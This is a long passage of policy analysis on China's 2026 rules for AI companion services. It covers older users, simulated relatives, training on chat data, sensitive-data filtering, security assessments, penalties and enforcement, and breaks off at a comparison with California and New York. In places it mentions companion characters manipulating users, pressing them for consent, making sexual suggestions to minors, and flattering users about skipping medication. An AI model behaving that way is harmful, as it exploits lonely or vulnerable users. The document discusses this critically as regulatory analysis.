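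Article 6 encourages companionship for older people but gives providers no money, and a company that builds a companion for widows has the same duties as one that builds virtual girlfriends. The encouragement is mainly a signal to local governments and investors about which products the state would like to see. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) cites an industry estimate of 50 billion yuan for China's companion market in 2025 and a forecast of more than 120 billion by 2027, with people aged 18 to 24 making up about 65% of users. Those totals must include far more than companion apps, whose known revenues are much smaller. But if the age split is even roughly right, companies have been building mostly for the young, and the market may need the signal.

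### An ageing population and its care programmes

China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, 23% of its population. According to Just Security, more than half of them are "empty-nest" (空巢) elderly. The term covers couples as well as people living alone. In a 2021 national survey of older people, 14.2% lived alone and 45.5% lived only with a spouse. If the share living alone has not changed, it now amounts to about 46 million people.

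The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for faster development of companion applications and presented them as a social good. In an official commentary on the draft measures, Li Qiangzhi of the state research institute CAICT quoted the plan's call to use AI in "emotional support and companionship" to build a "warmer" society (Geopolitechs' translation). Li then listed their dangers, including leaks of intimate data and withdrawal from real social life.

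Several programmes put this policy into practice. In June 2025 the industry and civil affairs ministries began a pilot scheme, due to run until 2027, to develop care robots and test them in homes, communities and care institutions. Beijing's Haidian district, home to many AI companies, has drafted a plan for 2026 to 2028 with 21 tasks. Haidian District's *关于《海淀区“人工智能+养老”三年行动计划（2026-2028年）（征求意见稿）》起草说明* lists smart care homes, demonstration households, an industrial park and a centre that would collect training data for care robots. The district also wants to hire older people to test products. In Hangzhou, a social welfare centre already has a care robot called Xiaoxi that runs on a large AI model. A photograph in Caixin's *China Proposes Rules on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025) shows a resident chatting with it.

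Much of this spending is more for care than for companionship. Local officials need to know which kind of product they are buying, because the Measures attach duties to companion robots that do not apply to robots for lifting people out of bed.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15, as translated by シティユーワ法律事務所, requires providers to give older users more guidance on healthy use, display safety risks prominently, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help about using the service, and safeguard their lawful rights. The Measures do not say who counts as old, but China's law on the rights of older people sets the age at 60.

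| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating an older user's relatives or "specific related persons" | Banned | No rule |
| Emergency contact | Required at registration; the provider also guides older users to set one | Required from users of all ages |
| When the provider calls the contact | Any danger to life, health or property during use | The thresholds for all adults: a clear threat to life or health, or a major financial loss |
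| Further help in such a case | A channel for psychological aid or emergency rescue | "Corresponding assistance", as for all adults |
| Guidance, risk warnings and answers to requests for help | Not mentioned | Required |

The higher threshold for calling a user's family could make a large difference when an older person falls ill. If a woman of 80 told her AI companion that she had been dizzy for three days and had stopped cooking, the draft would probably have required the provider to call her daughter, because her health was in danger. Under the final text, dizziness would hardly count as an extreme situation, so the provider could advise her to see a doctor without calling her daughter. The change spares older people many unwanted calls to their families, but some illnesses will go unnoticed for longer.

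Article 15's duty to respond to requests for help concerns requests about using the service, such as how to cancel a subscription, so it does not fill this gap. If a user says she has fallen in the bathroom and can't get up, Article 13 requires the provider to act.

Article 15 is very general compared with the rules for minors. It requires no special mode, time limit or spending limit. This is partly right, since a healthy 65-year-old does not need a guardian. 董 and 汪 think the article responds to possible cognitive decline and the risk of emotional manipulation. Their objection to using age as the only criterion applies here too, since the extra guidance covers a retired engineer who writes software but not a 50-year-old man with early dementia.

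Their remedy is less convincing for older people. They would require older users, minors and people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems to name a guardian or emergency contact at registration, which Article 12 already requires of everyone. For users in the last group, the provider would also need the contact's consent before offering emotional companionship. Yet the two scholars say the contact should support the user's decisions and not control access, which is hard to reconcile with requiring consent.

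### The dropped ban on simulated relatives

Commentators described the draft's ban differently. Singer and Sheehan wrote that AI systems would be barred from imitating the user's relatives, which suggests copying a real person, such as a son in another city. Geopolitechs described a ban on simulating family relationships, which would also cover an invented granddaughter. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* translates "specific related persons" as "specific acquaintances", so the ban might also have covered an old friend.

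The issuing bodies do not seem to have publicly explained why they dropped the ban. Concordia AI thinks the final text generally removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. The ban fits that description, because a provider can block a character labelled "husband", but a user can ask any character to call her by a pet name and talk like her husband. The ban was also in tension with the draft's encouragement of companionship for older people. Sixth Tone made a similar point when it reported that the draft would rein in AI boyfriends and girlfriends while encouraging similar services for older users.

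A widow of 70 might give an app her late husband's letters and voice messages and talk every evening to a character made from them, knowing that he is dead. Many people talk to a photograph or at a grave, and few people think the state should stop them. A ban would have denied her, solely because of her age, something that a widow of 59 could have. If the conversations comfort her and she still sees her friends, it is hard to say what harm a ban would have prevented.

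Unlike a photograph, a character modelled on someone who has died can answer, and a company controls the answers. If the character recommends a health supplement, an older user may trust the advice because she trusted the person. The company can also shut the character down. Just Security reports that after Doubao and Qwen closed their characters, some users on the social platform Rednote mourned those modelled on dead relatives or partners. For these users the closure was something like a second bereavement, but Article 20 only required the companies to give them notice.

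A widow may want an AI character based on her late husband, while her son finds it grotesque. China's Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents take legal action over misuse of the person's name, likeness or reputation, but it does not clearly settle what happens when they disagree.

Simulating a living child raises different problems, because it may reduce contact between parent and child. A father whose son works on a cargo ship might enjoy a nightly chat with a character that sounds like him. The son can consent to the use of his voice, as the rules on deep synthesis require. But he may phone less once he knows that his father has the app for company. Chinese law requires family members who live apart from an older relative to visit or send greetings often, and a simulation does not fulfil that duty. The father may stop phoning too, because the character is always available.

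Deception is much harder to defend. A family might set up a simulated son so that a frail mother never learns that her real son has died. Article 18 requires the provider to tell her that she is talking to an AI, and the Measures make no exception for well-meant deception.

Even an honest provider would find it difficult to simulate a dead relative for someone with dementia. A woman who keeps forgetting that her husband is dead would need frequent reminders that the voice is artificial, and with each one she could learn of his death again. Without the reminders, she would believe he was alive. A provider that knows of her condition should probably refuse to simulate him.

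The five bodies were therefore right to drop a ban based only on age, but they could have replaced it with narrower rules. A character that plays a relative should never sell anything or ask for money. An app should need a living person's consent to copy them, even if it copies only their writing style. A provider should also check that the user understands what the character is. The advance risk assessment that 董 and 汪 propose could serve this purpose. It would be modelled on the questions that financial firms ask before selling risky investments, and would cover digital literacy and cognition. Users could appeal the result to a human reviewer.

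### Whether companions make older people less lonely

*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026), a Beijing Review article, describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun. Her daughter gave her a smart speaker, and she has talked to it every day for two years. Her daughter also taught her to use an AI assistant on her phone and stuck instructions to the back of the case. Chen's memory is poor, and she likes that the AI never loses patience when she repeats a question. Her children cannot always be with her, and she says she feels "much more at ease" with the speaker around.

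Her account is believable, and the reassurance it describes is a benefit that younger reviewers of companion apps could easily miss. But reassurance is different from reduced loneliness, and one interview can't show whether Chen would have been lonelier without the speaker or whether her daughter now visits more or less often.

The evidence that commentators cite for a benefit is weak. Just Security cites a finding that even brief exchanges with a chatbot can ease loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults. This doesn't show a lasting benefit, and almost any friendly contact might have the same effect. 杨 cites a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, published in April 2026, which found that AI companions can ease loneliness but linked long-term use to more anxiety and depression. That link may arise partly because people who are becoming depressed use chatbots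 for longer. Neither the Finnish study nor the MIT and OpenAI trial focused on older people.

Older experiments with robots had better comparison groups. In *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (2013), Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned 40 residents of a New Zealand care facility to a control group or to sessions with Paro, a robotic seal, twice a week for 12 weeks. Loneliness fell in the Paro group relative to the control group. The sample was small, and Paro responds to touch and sound but does not talk. It would fall outside the Measures, and its success is only weak evidence of how a character that talks and remembers a user's life would affect older people.

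The public programmes could produce much better evidence at little extra cost. Haidian, for example, could give AI companions to a randomly chosen half of its demonstration households immediately and to the other half six months later. During those six months, researchers could compare the two groups on loneliness, depression and the number of calls and visits from family. The last measure matters because a companion could make someone feel less lonely while their family slowly withdraws. Researchers could also add a third group that receives a weekly phone call from a volunteer, to test whether the technology works better than a cheaper kind of company.

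### Fraud, spending and health advice

In a scam common in China, a caller pretends to be a police officer and tells the victim to move their savings to a "safe account". If an older victim mentions this to an AI companion, the provider could stop the transfer by calling the victim's emergency contact, but Article 13 requires that call only if the loss is "major".

That word is a problem for poor users. Many older people in the countryside receive a basic pension of little more than 200 yuan a month, so a loss of 1,000 yuan could equal nearly five months' pension. A company in Shanghai might think the same loss trivial. Regulators could largely solve this by telling providers to judge a loss against what the user can afford.

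An older user's emergency contact may also be the person taking their money. If a woman tells her AI companion that her son has been emptying her account, a call to the son will warn him and may put her in danger. The Measures do not specify what the provider should do in this case, though it could reasonably offer her a different contact or a way to reach the police.

Ordinary spending is harder to regulate because older adults have the right to spend their own money unwisely. Article 14 lets guardians restrict a minor's payments, but adult children get no such power over their parents. Small daily payments made without pressure from the character would usually fall outside Article 8(6)'s ban on manipulation, even if they used up the user's pension. A provider could let users set a monthly spending limit and show them how much they have spent. This would fit Article 15's duty to guide healthy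 use and would not give relatives control over the user's money.

Chen's questions show how easily companionship turns into health advice. She has asked whether she can eat sweet potatoes for breakfast with diabetes, and whether she can safely take her blood pressure medicine with cold medicine. 杨 reports that the answers were thoughtful and well organised, but such answers can still be wrong. Some cold medicines contain pseudoephedrine, which can raise blood pressure, so the right answer depends on which cold medicine she means.

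Article 31 requires human-like services that touch on health or finance to follow the rules for those fields too. National rules on online medicine from 2022 already forbid AI from taking a doctor's place in diagnosis and treatment or generating prescriptions automatically. Those rules probably allow a companion to give general information about sweet potatoes, but one that tells a particular patient to halve a dose very likely breaks them, even if the app is presented as a friend.

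Sycophancy is a particular danger here because someone who dislikes a drug's side effects may want to hear that missing a few days is harmless. A good companion would answer Chen's question about cold medicine by first asking which one she has, then telling her to check with a pharmacist before taking it.

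## What providers may do with users' conversations

If Chen asked a companion app about her diabetes and her blood pressure medicine, the app's provider would learn about her health. Article 16 governs what a provider may do with such conversations, which the Measures call "interaction data" (交互数据). The Measures give chat records as an example but do not define the term.

In シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, the article has four parts:

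- The provider must protect interaction data with encryption, access controls and similar measures, and must put "data property rights" into practice as the law provides.
- It may not give the data to a third party unless a law provides otherwise or the rights holder clearly consents.
- It must let users copy and delete their chat history.
- It may not train models on interaction data that is the user's sensitive personal information, unless the user gives separate consent or a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

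Encryption gives conversations with an AI companion less privacy than messages in a private messaging app, where only the people talking can read them. The companion's model usually runs on the provider's servers and needs the plain text to produce a reply, so the provider can read the whole conversation. Encryption mainly protects against theft, and access controls limit which employees can read the conversations.

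The ban on sharing seems to conflict with Article 13, which requires providers to contact a user's family in a crisis. Article 16 makes an exception for "laws", but the Measures are only a departmental rule, so the exception doesn't seem to cover Article 13. The Personal Information Protection Law probably resolves this, because it allows companies to process data without consent in an emergency to protect life, health or property. Article 16 protects conversations much less from the state than from advertisers, because its exception lets the police obtain conversations under the Cybersecurity Law, which requires companies to assist them.

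### What counts as sensitive

Article 28 of the Personal Information Protection Law defines sensitive personal information as information that, once leaked or illegally used, can easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property (as translated in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information*). The article's examples are biometrics, religious belief, specific identities, health, financial accounts, whereabouts and any personal information about a child under 14. "Separate consent" means that the user agrees to one particular use, apart from the general terms of service.

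In 2024, the standards committee TC260 issued more detailed guidelines on sensitive personal information. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Guidelines on Identifying Sensitive Personal Information* (2024), they count symptoms and medical history as health information and personal income as financial information. They also list sexual orientation and sex life, but not purchase records or browsing history. A national standard with much the same list, GB/T 45574-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is only recommended, according to Morgan Lewis' *China’s New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1* (2025).

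The test of harm takes precedence over both lists. DLA Piper's *China definition and handling of sensitive personal information helpfully clarified* (2025) explains that a listed item can be non-sensitive if exposing it would do no harm, and that items harmless on their own can become sensitive when combined.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much companion chat is sensitive, but the share must vary widely between users. Mei's fantasy story may contain almost nothing sensitive, while the chats of someone who talks about depression and sex every night are almost entirely sensitive. For a child under 14, even a remark about a favourite dinosaur is sensitive if the provider can connect it to the child.

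The lists omit several things people confide, including affairs, family quarrels and political opinions. A regulator could still treat these as sensitive under the harm test, since exposing an affair, for example, can damage someone's dignity. Read broadly, that test would cover most of what people tell only their AI companion.

### From separate consent back to an opt-out

The CAC's draft required providers to get separate consent before training on any interaction data, sensitive or not. Singer and Sheehan considered this the most burdensome of the draft's operating requirements, because almost all Chinese AI companies use conversations to keep training their models. They called it a prime candidate for softening or removal, and the five bodies later softened it.

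There was a precedent in TC260's security requirements for generative AI. Under the draft, providers would have needed users' authorisation before training on what they typed. The final document required only an easy way to opt out, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

The current version of those requirements is GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended national standard for generative AI. The State Administration for Market Regulation's text requires providers to tell users prominently that they train on user input and to let users turn this off, for example within four clicks of the main screen. The standard also has consent rules for personal information in training data, so the final Article 16 changes less than it may appear to.

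| Content of the chat | GB/T 45654-2025 | Draft of the Measures | Final Article 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | Opt-out | Separate consent | No consent rule |
| Ordinary personal information | Consent and opt-out | Separate consent | No consent rule |
| Sensitive personal information | Separate consent and opt-out | Separate consent | Separate consent |

The standard and the Personal Information Protection Law still apply where Article 16 has no consent rule. For sensitive information, Article 16 repeats an existing requirement but puts it in a binding rule written for companion services.

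In practice, a provider can treat a user's acceptance of its privacy policy as consent to ordinary training, then offer the opt-out in the settings. Zhang Li, the law professor whom 法治日报 interviewed about companion robots, thinks this is inadequate because training is important enough to need its own prominent prompt and the user's agreement. That would restore much of the draft's rule. Wang Fei, a lawyer in the same interview, prefers a separate permission for each use of the data.

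The default matters because many people never open the settings page. The draft barred providers from training on the conversations of users who made no choice, but the final text allows it for ordinary conversations.

In a companion app, a character could undermine separate consent by saying that it wants to understand the user better and then showing the consent button. A lonely user might agree to please it. The company should make the request itself, in a plain window, and refusing should not change how the character behaves.

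### One evening's messages

Suppose Lin, who is 29, has accepted an app's privacy policy. She has neither opted out of training nor given separate consent. The table sorts some of the messages she sends her AI companion.

| Lin's message | Usable for training by default? | What a filter must detect |
|---|---|---|
| "I burned the noodles again." | Yes | That nothing in it is sensitive |
| "I spent 300 yuan on a coat." | Yes | That the sum is a purchase |
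| "I get 6,200 a month." | No | That the sum is her income |
| "I stopped the sertraline because it made me sick." | No | That sertraline is an antidepressant |
| "Mum still doesn't know about my girlfriend." | No | That Lin is a woman, so the message reveals her sexual orientation |
| "We sang quietly so the neighbours wouldn't hear." | Not if this was worship | What kind of gathering it was |
| "My sister lost the baby in March." | No | That the health information is about someone else |
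| "I drank the poison and woke up as a ghost." | Yes, if it belongs to a story | Whether Lin or her character is speaking |
| "Yes, since I was sixteen." | No | That the companion had asked whether she cuts herself |

A keyword list would catch the mention of sertraline and perhaps the mention of income. The other sensitive messages contain no single word that identifies them as sensitive, so the filter has to use the earlier conversation and sometimes Lin's profile. It also has to check the companion's replies, because "I'm sorry the depression is back" reveals as much as Lin's own words.

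Lin's consent is not enough for the app to use her message about her sister's miscarriage. Article 16 protects the user's own sensitive information, but GB/T 45654-2025 requires separate consent from each person the data concerns. The app has no realistic way to ask the sister, so it should leave the message out.

Messages that are harmless on their own may reveal sensitive information when combined, and a filter that checks one message at a time would miss this. If Lin mentions her employer one week, her bus stop the next and her working hours a month later, someone who reads all three messages could work out where to find her each evening.

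The provider might instead remove Lin's name and argue that the rest is anonymous. Chinese law exempts anonymised data, but only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the process. Months of detailed conversation rarely meet that condition, since a colleague could recognise Lin from her stories. A model may also memorise unusual passages and reproduce them for a stranger.

A filter for companion chats would need to be extremely accurate to satisfy GB/T 45654-2025. In one of the standard's tests, an assessor draws at least 4,000 items at random from all the training data, and every item drawn that contains sensitive information must have separate consent. Suppose 20% of chat messages are sensitive, nobody has consented, and the filter removes 99% of the sensitive messages and none of the others. Of every 1,000 messages, 802 remain, and two of these are sensitive. The chance that 4,000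 randomly drawn messages include no sensitive ones is (1 − 2/802)^4000, or about 1 in 22,000.

If the provider mixes the same chats into an otherwise clean collection 100 times larger, the chance of passing rises to about 90%, even though the data contains just as many of its users' secrets. The test is therefore strict for a small collection of chats and weak for a huge general one. Both calculations assume that the assessor recognises every sensitive message, which is unlikely when a message such as "Yes, since I was sixteen" is sensitive only because of the question it answers.

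### Who owns a companion's memory

Article 16 mentions data property rights but does not specify who holds them. The phrase comes from a wider Chinese policy on data as an economic resource. Shen Weixing (2025), a law professor at Tsinghua University, quotes the policy's main principle in *论数据来源者与数据处理者的权利义务关系*. Under this principle, people whose activity helps generate data may obtain it, or copy and transfer it, while companies may control the data they lawfully hold. Shen calls the result "parallel holding" (平行持有), in which both sides have rights over the same data.

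Zhang Li takes a similar view of companion robots. Zhang thinks that saying the data "belongs to the user" expresses a value but is not legally rigorous. Users have the right to control their personal information and seek remedies, and buying or activating a robot does not give its maker permanent, irrevocable consent. But a model's parameters, or properly anonymised results, do not simply belong to one user.

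Lin can therefore take a copy of her chats but cannot claim a share of the model trained on them. The app's notes about her are harder to classify. They may record that she hates coriander and fears her father, and without them the companion would no longer seem to know her. Because the notes come from her conversations, the better reading is that they are interaction data, which she may copy and delete, though a provider could argue that they are its own product.

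Deleting a message under Article 16 removes it from the provider's records but not from a model that has already trained on it, a limit the article does not mention. Retraining a large model for each deletion would be far too expensive, and withdrawing consent does not make earlier training unlawful. Lin's decision before training therefore matters much more than her decision afterwards, which is an argument for the draft's stricter rule.

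### Reading chats to protect people

Article 13 requires providers to spot crises, Article 14 to identify minors, and Article 18 to respond when they find signs of dependence. Providers can hardly do this without examining intimate conversations. Lin's messages about stopping her medication and cutting herself are among her most private, and they are also the two most important for detecting a crisis.

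Articles 13 and 14 both require providers to protect privacy, but neither explains how to do so while analysing chats for safety. Article 16 restricts training on chats and sharing them but does not forbid this analysis, so the legal conflict is smaller than the practical one. A user such as Lin may still feel watched and say less. Jeremy Daum objects to humans taking over these conversations because people believe they are private, and the same objection applies to silent monitoring.

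Article 16's requirement for separate consent conflicts with a provider's need for data to build a better detector of users in danger. The best training examples would be real conversations with such users, and the article refers to training models in general, so it seems to cover a safety model as much as the companion. The provider would have to ask people in crisis, who are in a poor position to consent, and those who agreed might not resemble the rest. It could ask users well before any crisis or use invented conversations, though invented ones may lack the indirect phrasing that makes real cases hard to recognise.

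Zhang Li proposes that robots process data on the device wherever possible, without storing it in the cloud. A home robot would keep its sensors off unless it needed them, show clearly when its camera or microphone was on, and offer an easy way to turn them off. Raw recordings would not normally be kept for long.

A phone app could use the same approach for crises. A small model on the phone would score each message, offer comfort when the score rose, and alert the provider only when the danger was clear. This would protect privacy mainly if the companion also ran on the phone, since otherwise every message would go to the provider's servers anyway. An on-device companion would be less capable, though, and a small detector would probably miss more of the ambiguous cases that already confuse large models. GB/T 45654-2025 also requires on-device services to keep safety logs that the provider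 can upload or the device can export, so the conversations might not stay entirely private even then.

For apps that run on servers, it is more practical to separate the uses of the data. Software could check each message for danger, discard the result if it found none, and never pass the text to the team that trains models. An employee would see a conversation only after a serious alert, and then only the few messages needed to judge it. GB/T 45574-2025 already recommends suitable controls, which, according to DLA Piper's summary, include monthly audits of access logs and permissions, limits on copying, and on-screen watermarks that identify the viewer.

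Users cannot see whether a company follows such rules. Zhang Li suggests that regulators require larger or riskier services to explain where their data goes and who can access it. In a dispute, the Personal Information Protection Law already requires the company to prove that it was not at fault. A provider could go further and show Lin a record of each time an employee opened her chats and why. It could delay this briefly if telling her immediately might put her in danger.

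## Security assessments, penalties and responsibility for harm

Regulators learn how a provider handles chats, crises and children mainly from a report the provider writes about itself. Articles 22 to 30 govern this report, the official checks on it and the penalties for breaking the Measures. Article 3 calls for "classified and graded" supervision (分类分级监管), which these articles would have to put into practice.

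### Whether supervision is really graded

Classifying means sorting services by type, and grading means sorting them by risk, so that a dangerous service has more duties than a harmless one. Article 3 combines this approach with "inclusive and prudent" supervision, a Chinese policy phrase for giving a new industry room to develop. The CAC's draft used both phrases and also aimed to prevent "abuse and loss of control". The five bodies replaced that aim with a milder one, encouraging services to develop for the good.

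The Measures do treat some users and products differently. Minors and older people have their own articles, and services that touch on health or finance must also follow the rules for those fields. Article 9 requires providers to match their moderation staff and technology to the type and size of the service and to its users. But no article divides services into levels with different duties. Article 22 comes closest. In シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, a provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial branch of the CAC when:

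- it launches a human-like interactive service or adds such functions to an existing one;
- new technology changes the service significantly;
- the service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- there are security risks that may affect national security, the public interest or the like;
- the CAC and other departments specify a further case.

CAC branches at provincial level or above can also order an assessment themselves.

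Every new service needs a security assessment at launch, regardless of its user numbers. The user thresholds matter more for apps that were already running on 15 July 2026. A companion app that opened in 2024 has no launch to trigger an assessment, so its size is the clearest ground for requiring an assessment report. Read literally, Article 22 lets an older app with 90,000 monthly users go without one until it reaches a user threshold, changes significantly or presents a risk.

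The thresholds also produce a better report, because a provider with 100,000 monthly users has real conversations and complaints to report on. At launch, a provider can only describe its plans for spotting a suicidal user, and it cannot know how long people will stay in the app.

Registrations accumulate even when monthly use falls, so an app that has passed 1 million registered users will usually stay above that mark after most of them have left. Article 22 does not specify whether its provider must file one report or new ones periodically.

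A provider that crosses a threshold writes another report on the same subjects for the same office, but it does not move into a tier with extra duties. A service with 5 million monthly users has no duty that one with 5,000 lacks. By contrast, the European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties, including a yearly independent audit, on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

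The number of users is a poor measure of how dangerous a service is. A service where 3,000 recently bereaved people talk to simulated relatives may do more harm than one where 3 million people solve puzzles with a cartoon detective.

The Measures vary the response with the level of risk. Under Article 24, a provider that finds a "major" security risk in its service must keep records and take steps such as restricting functions or stopping service to users. Under Article 29, officials can summon a company's head over a "relatively large" risk, which seems to be a lower threshold, though the Measures define neither term.

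董 and 汪 reach a similar conclusion. They write that the Measures do not develop the principles in Article 3 fully or clearly enough, and that grading without sound criteria can become a formality. They would match services to users at three levels:

- High-risk users without a guardian or other support would face limits on the most immersive functions, or lose them.
- Users at some risk who can still judge for themselves would get time limits, fewer functions or stronger warnings.
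- Everyone else would have the ordinary safeguards.

The provider would repeat its assessment when a user's behaviour changed sharply or when the user was about to open a highly immersive function. It could not use the results to build advertising profiles or charge users different prices.

This would be real grading, but it would grade users, so the provider would have to assess each user's mental state. Grading a service's functions instead would be simpler and less intrusive. Romantic role play, copies of real people and emotional counselling could form a higher level with stricter duties, however many people used them.

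### What the assessment covers

Article 23 lists the subjects on which a provider must concentrate:

1. its security safeguards;
2. its handling of training data;
3. how it identifies users in extreme situations, responds to emergencies and manages interventions;
4. the number of users, the time they spend and their ages;
5. its protections for minors, older people and similar groups;
6. its handling of complaints and reports from users and the public;
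7. its correction of major risks that it or the regulators have found;
8. anything else that deserves particular attention.

The list is sensible, and the fourth item could reveal a lot. A table of hours spent by age group would show whether many 15-year-olds use an app at two in the morning, provided the app records their ages correctly. Beijing News found in August 2026 that some apps recorded every child as an adult, so their tables would show no child users.

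Article 23 sets no pass mark and does not require providers to use an outside assessor or publish the report. A provider could meet the third item with a paragraph about its "comprehensive crisis mechanism". It would be much more useful to report how many alerts the detector raised, how many were correct and how long staff took to respond. The CAC could ask for these figures without changing the Measures, because Article 22 already lets it order an assessment.

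The draft's list of triggers was wider in one respect because, according to CTILS, it included risks to the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, and inadequate security measures. The final text lists only national security and the public interest, followed by an open-ended "and the like". A design flaw that distresses a few hundred people was clearly a trigger under the draft, but whether it is one now depends on how an official interprets "and the like".

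### Checks by app stores and officials

Latham & Watkins read Article 22 as requiring the report before launch. The Measures do not make the provider wait for approval, so the assessment is not formally a licence, but app stores' duties under Article 25 bring it closer to one. App stores must check a service's assessment and filings, and if the service breaks the rules, they must refuse to list it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it.

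An app store can easily check that a report exists, but it cannot judge the report's quality. Stores have begun similar checks under older rules. According to the CAC's notice of 6 July 2026 on its campaign against the misuse of AI, Huawei added a special review of generative AI registrations and content labels to its app store. Article 25 does not help with AI companions that people use through a website, or robots that come with their software installed.

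The provincial branch of the CAC must review the reports in writing every year and verify them. If a provider has not carried out its assessment as the Measures require, the branch must order it to do so by a deadline and may inspect the company's premises if necessary (Article 27). A written review will catch a missing report or an obvious contradiction, but someone has to test a character to find out whether it soothes a suicidal user.

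The testing platform in Article 28 could help with that. The CAC and other departments are to guide the building of an "AI sandbox", and providers are encouraged to connect to it for technical experiments and security tests. In engineering, a sandbox is an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no damage, while in regulation it is a supervised trial in which some rules are relaxed for a company. 董 and 汪 read Article 28 in the regulatory sense, as controlled room for trial and error that also narrows the gap between what companies and regulators know. The text supports only the engineering sense, since it contains no relief from any duty or penalty.

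A provider could use the platform to run a thousand scripted farewells or crisis conversations before releasing a new model, but it has little reason to do so voluntarily if the regulator could see bad results. The platform would be far more attractive if providers were guaranteed that they could fix the faults they found there without a penalty.

Article 29 lets officials summon (约谈) a provider's legal representative or main person in charge when its service presents a relatively large risk or after a security incident. The officials set out what is wrong, and the provider must correct it. Chinese regulators often use the summons, which is quick, needs no finding of guilt and is not formally a penalty, so the company has little to challenge in court. Officials summoned Zhumengdao's operator in June 2025, a year before the Measures took effect.

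### The penalties in Article 30

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Another law or administrative regulation already covers the conduct | The penalties in that law |
| No higher law covers it | A warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem by a deadline; officials may also make the provider suspend new registrations or related services |
| The provider refuses to correct the problem, or the circumstances are serious | An order to stop the service concerned, and optionally a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
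| The breach endangers people's life or health and does actual harm | A fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

At the third stage, officials must order the provider to stop the service and may also fine it. Once there is harm, they must impose the higher fine, but the Measures do not specify how directly the breach must have caused the harm. If a provider failed to call an emergency contact and the user then attempted suicide, officials would have to decide whether a call would have made a difference.

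The fines are small relative to a successful company's revenue. Xingye and Talkie together earned 18.75 million US dollars in the first nine months of 2025, or about 69,000 dollars a day. The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, roughly 28,000 dollars, is about 0.15% of the nine-month total, or ten hours' revenue. This slightly understates the fine's impact because the total includes revenue from Talkie, which operates abroad. If Xingye earned only a tenth of the total, the fine would be about 1.5% of its nine-month revenue, or four days' revenue.

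A suspension can cost more than a fine. If a small app that earns 10,000 yuan a day is closed for eight weeks, it loses 560,000 yuan, nearly three times the maximum fine. Many of its users will also have switched to another companion app by the time it reopens.

The penalties in higher laws are also far larger. For serious breaches, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for breaking data and cybersecurity laws. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most serious failures to deal with illegal content.

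As a result, the smallest fines apply to the duties that are new in the Measures. A provider that trains a model on users' private medical information without consent risks a fine of 50 million yuan. If its characters persuade users to cut off their friends, the fine is at most 100,000 yuan, unless someone's life or health is harmed. This gives companies a reason to spend their compliance budgets on data and political content before user dependence.

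### Enforcement in 2026

Tian Feng, who heads a research institute, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the CAC's Shanghai branch had taken down 14,000 AI characters. That figure probably comes from a national count. In its notice of 6 July, the CAC reported that local branches had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products since April, including websites, apps and "agents". Officials also deleted more than 6 million pieces of content and acted against 26,000 accounts. The notice does not give separate figures for Shanghai or for companion characters, and the campaign's first phase mainly targeted unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels.

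The best-documented actions against companion apps began with tests by the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. In late April and early May, it tested EchoMe, Zhumengdao and a smaller app called 喵呜小手机, and found that users could skip minor mode with one tap and that characters made sexual suggestions.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 May | MoMood suspends its whole service to make changes |
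| 28 May | The CAC's branch in Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, confirms that it has had EchoMe withdrawn from app stores for correction |
| 26 June | The Shanghai branch promises closer guidance of local human-like services |
| 13 July | Zhumengdao, a Shanghai app, announces changes to its moderation, labels, age checks and minor mode |
| 15 July | The Measures take effect |
| 20 July | The CAC announces a four-month campaign to protect minors online |
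| 21 July | EchoMe is still missing from app stores |

The actions against EchoMe and MoMood came before the Measures took effect on 15 July, so neither is an example of their enforcement. Officials could already remove an app under older rules. The approaching date may have made companies more willing to comply, though bad publicity would also explain much of what they did. EchoMe's operator told the newspaper that its new version would send users under 18 to minor mode and require a real name from adults. MoMood was running again by 14 July.

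喵呜小手机 is a clearer test of the Measures. When the newspaper's reporters returned on 15 July, the app had added real-name checks. But it still had many sexualised characters, both its own and ones published by users, including one described as 16 years old. That content appears to breach Article 8(1) on the first day a regulator could have applied it.

AI characters are only a small part of the 20 July campaign. The CAC's announcement lists AI software that creates unsuitable characters and produces suggestive or vulgar content, alongside more than a dozen other problems, such as dangerous internet challenges and the sale of e-cigarettes. The second phase also covers the children's sections of app stores and children's smartwatches. The CAC's Shanghai branch had also been working since late June on the second phase of the campaign against AI misuse, and a July report by the news site Jiemian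 stressed the protection of minors.

Neither the CAC's July notices nor Southern Metropolis Daily's report of 21 July mentions a fine under the Measures. An early fine would have been surprising, because Article 30 normally requires officials to order a correction first. Local branches may also impose small penalties that go unreported. Criminal courts imposed the heaviest known punishments for companion services in 2026, in the AlienChat and Yuyao pornography cases.

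More basically, supervision may stay uneven because the conversations are private. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily that such one-to-one conversations are especially hard to supervise and that it is still unknown how well the rules will work. A regulator can quickly review an app's public characters, but to learn what they tell a user after three months, it needs the user's chats, a long test or a complaint.

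### The laws of California and New York

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. The table shows both as enacted.

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is an AI | For all users | For known minors, and for anyone if a reasonable person could be misled | For all users, at the start of an interaction but no more than once a day |
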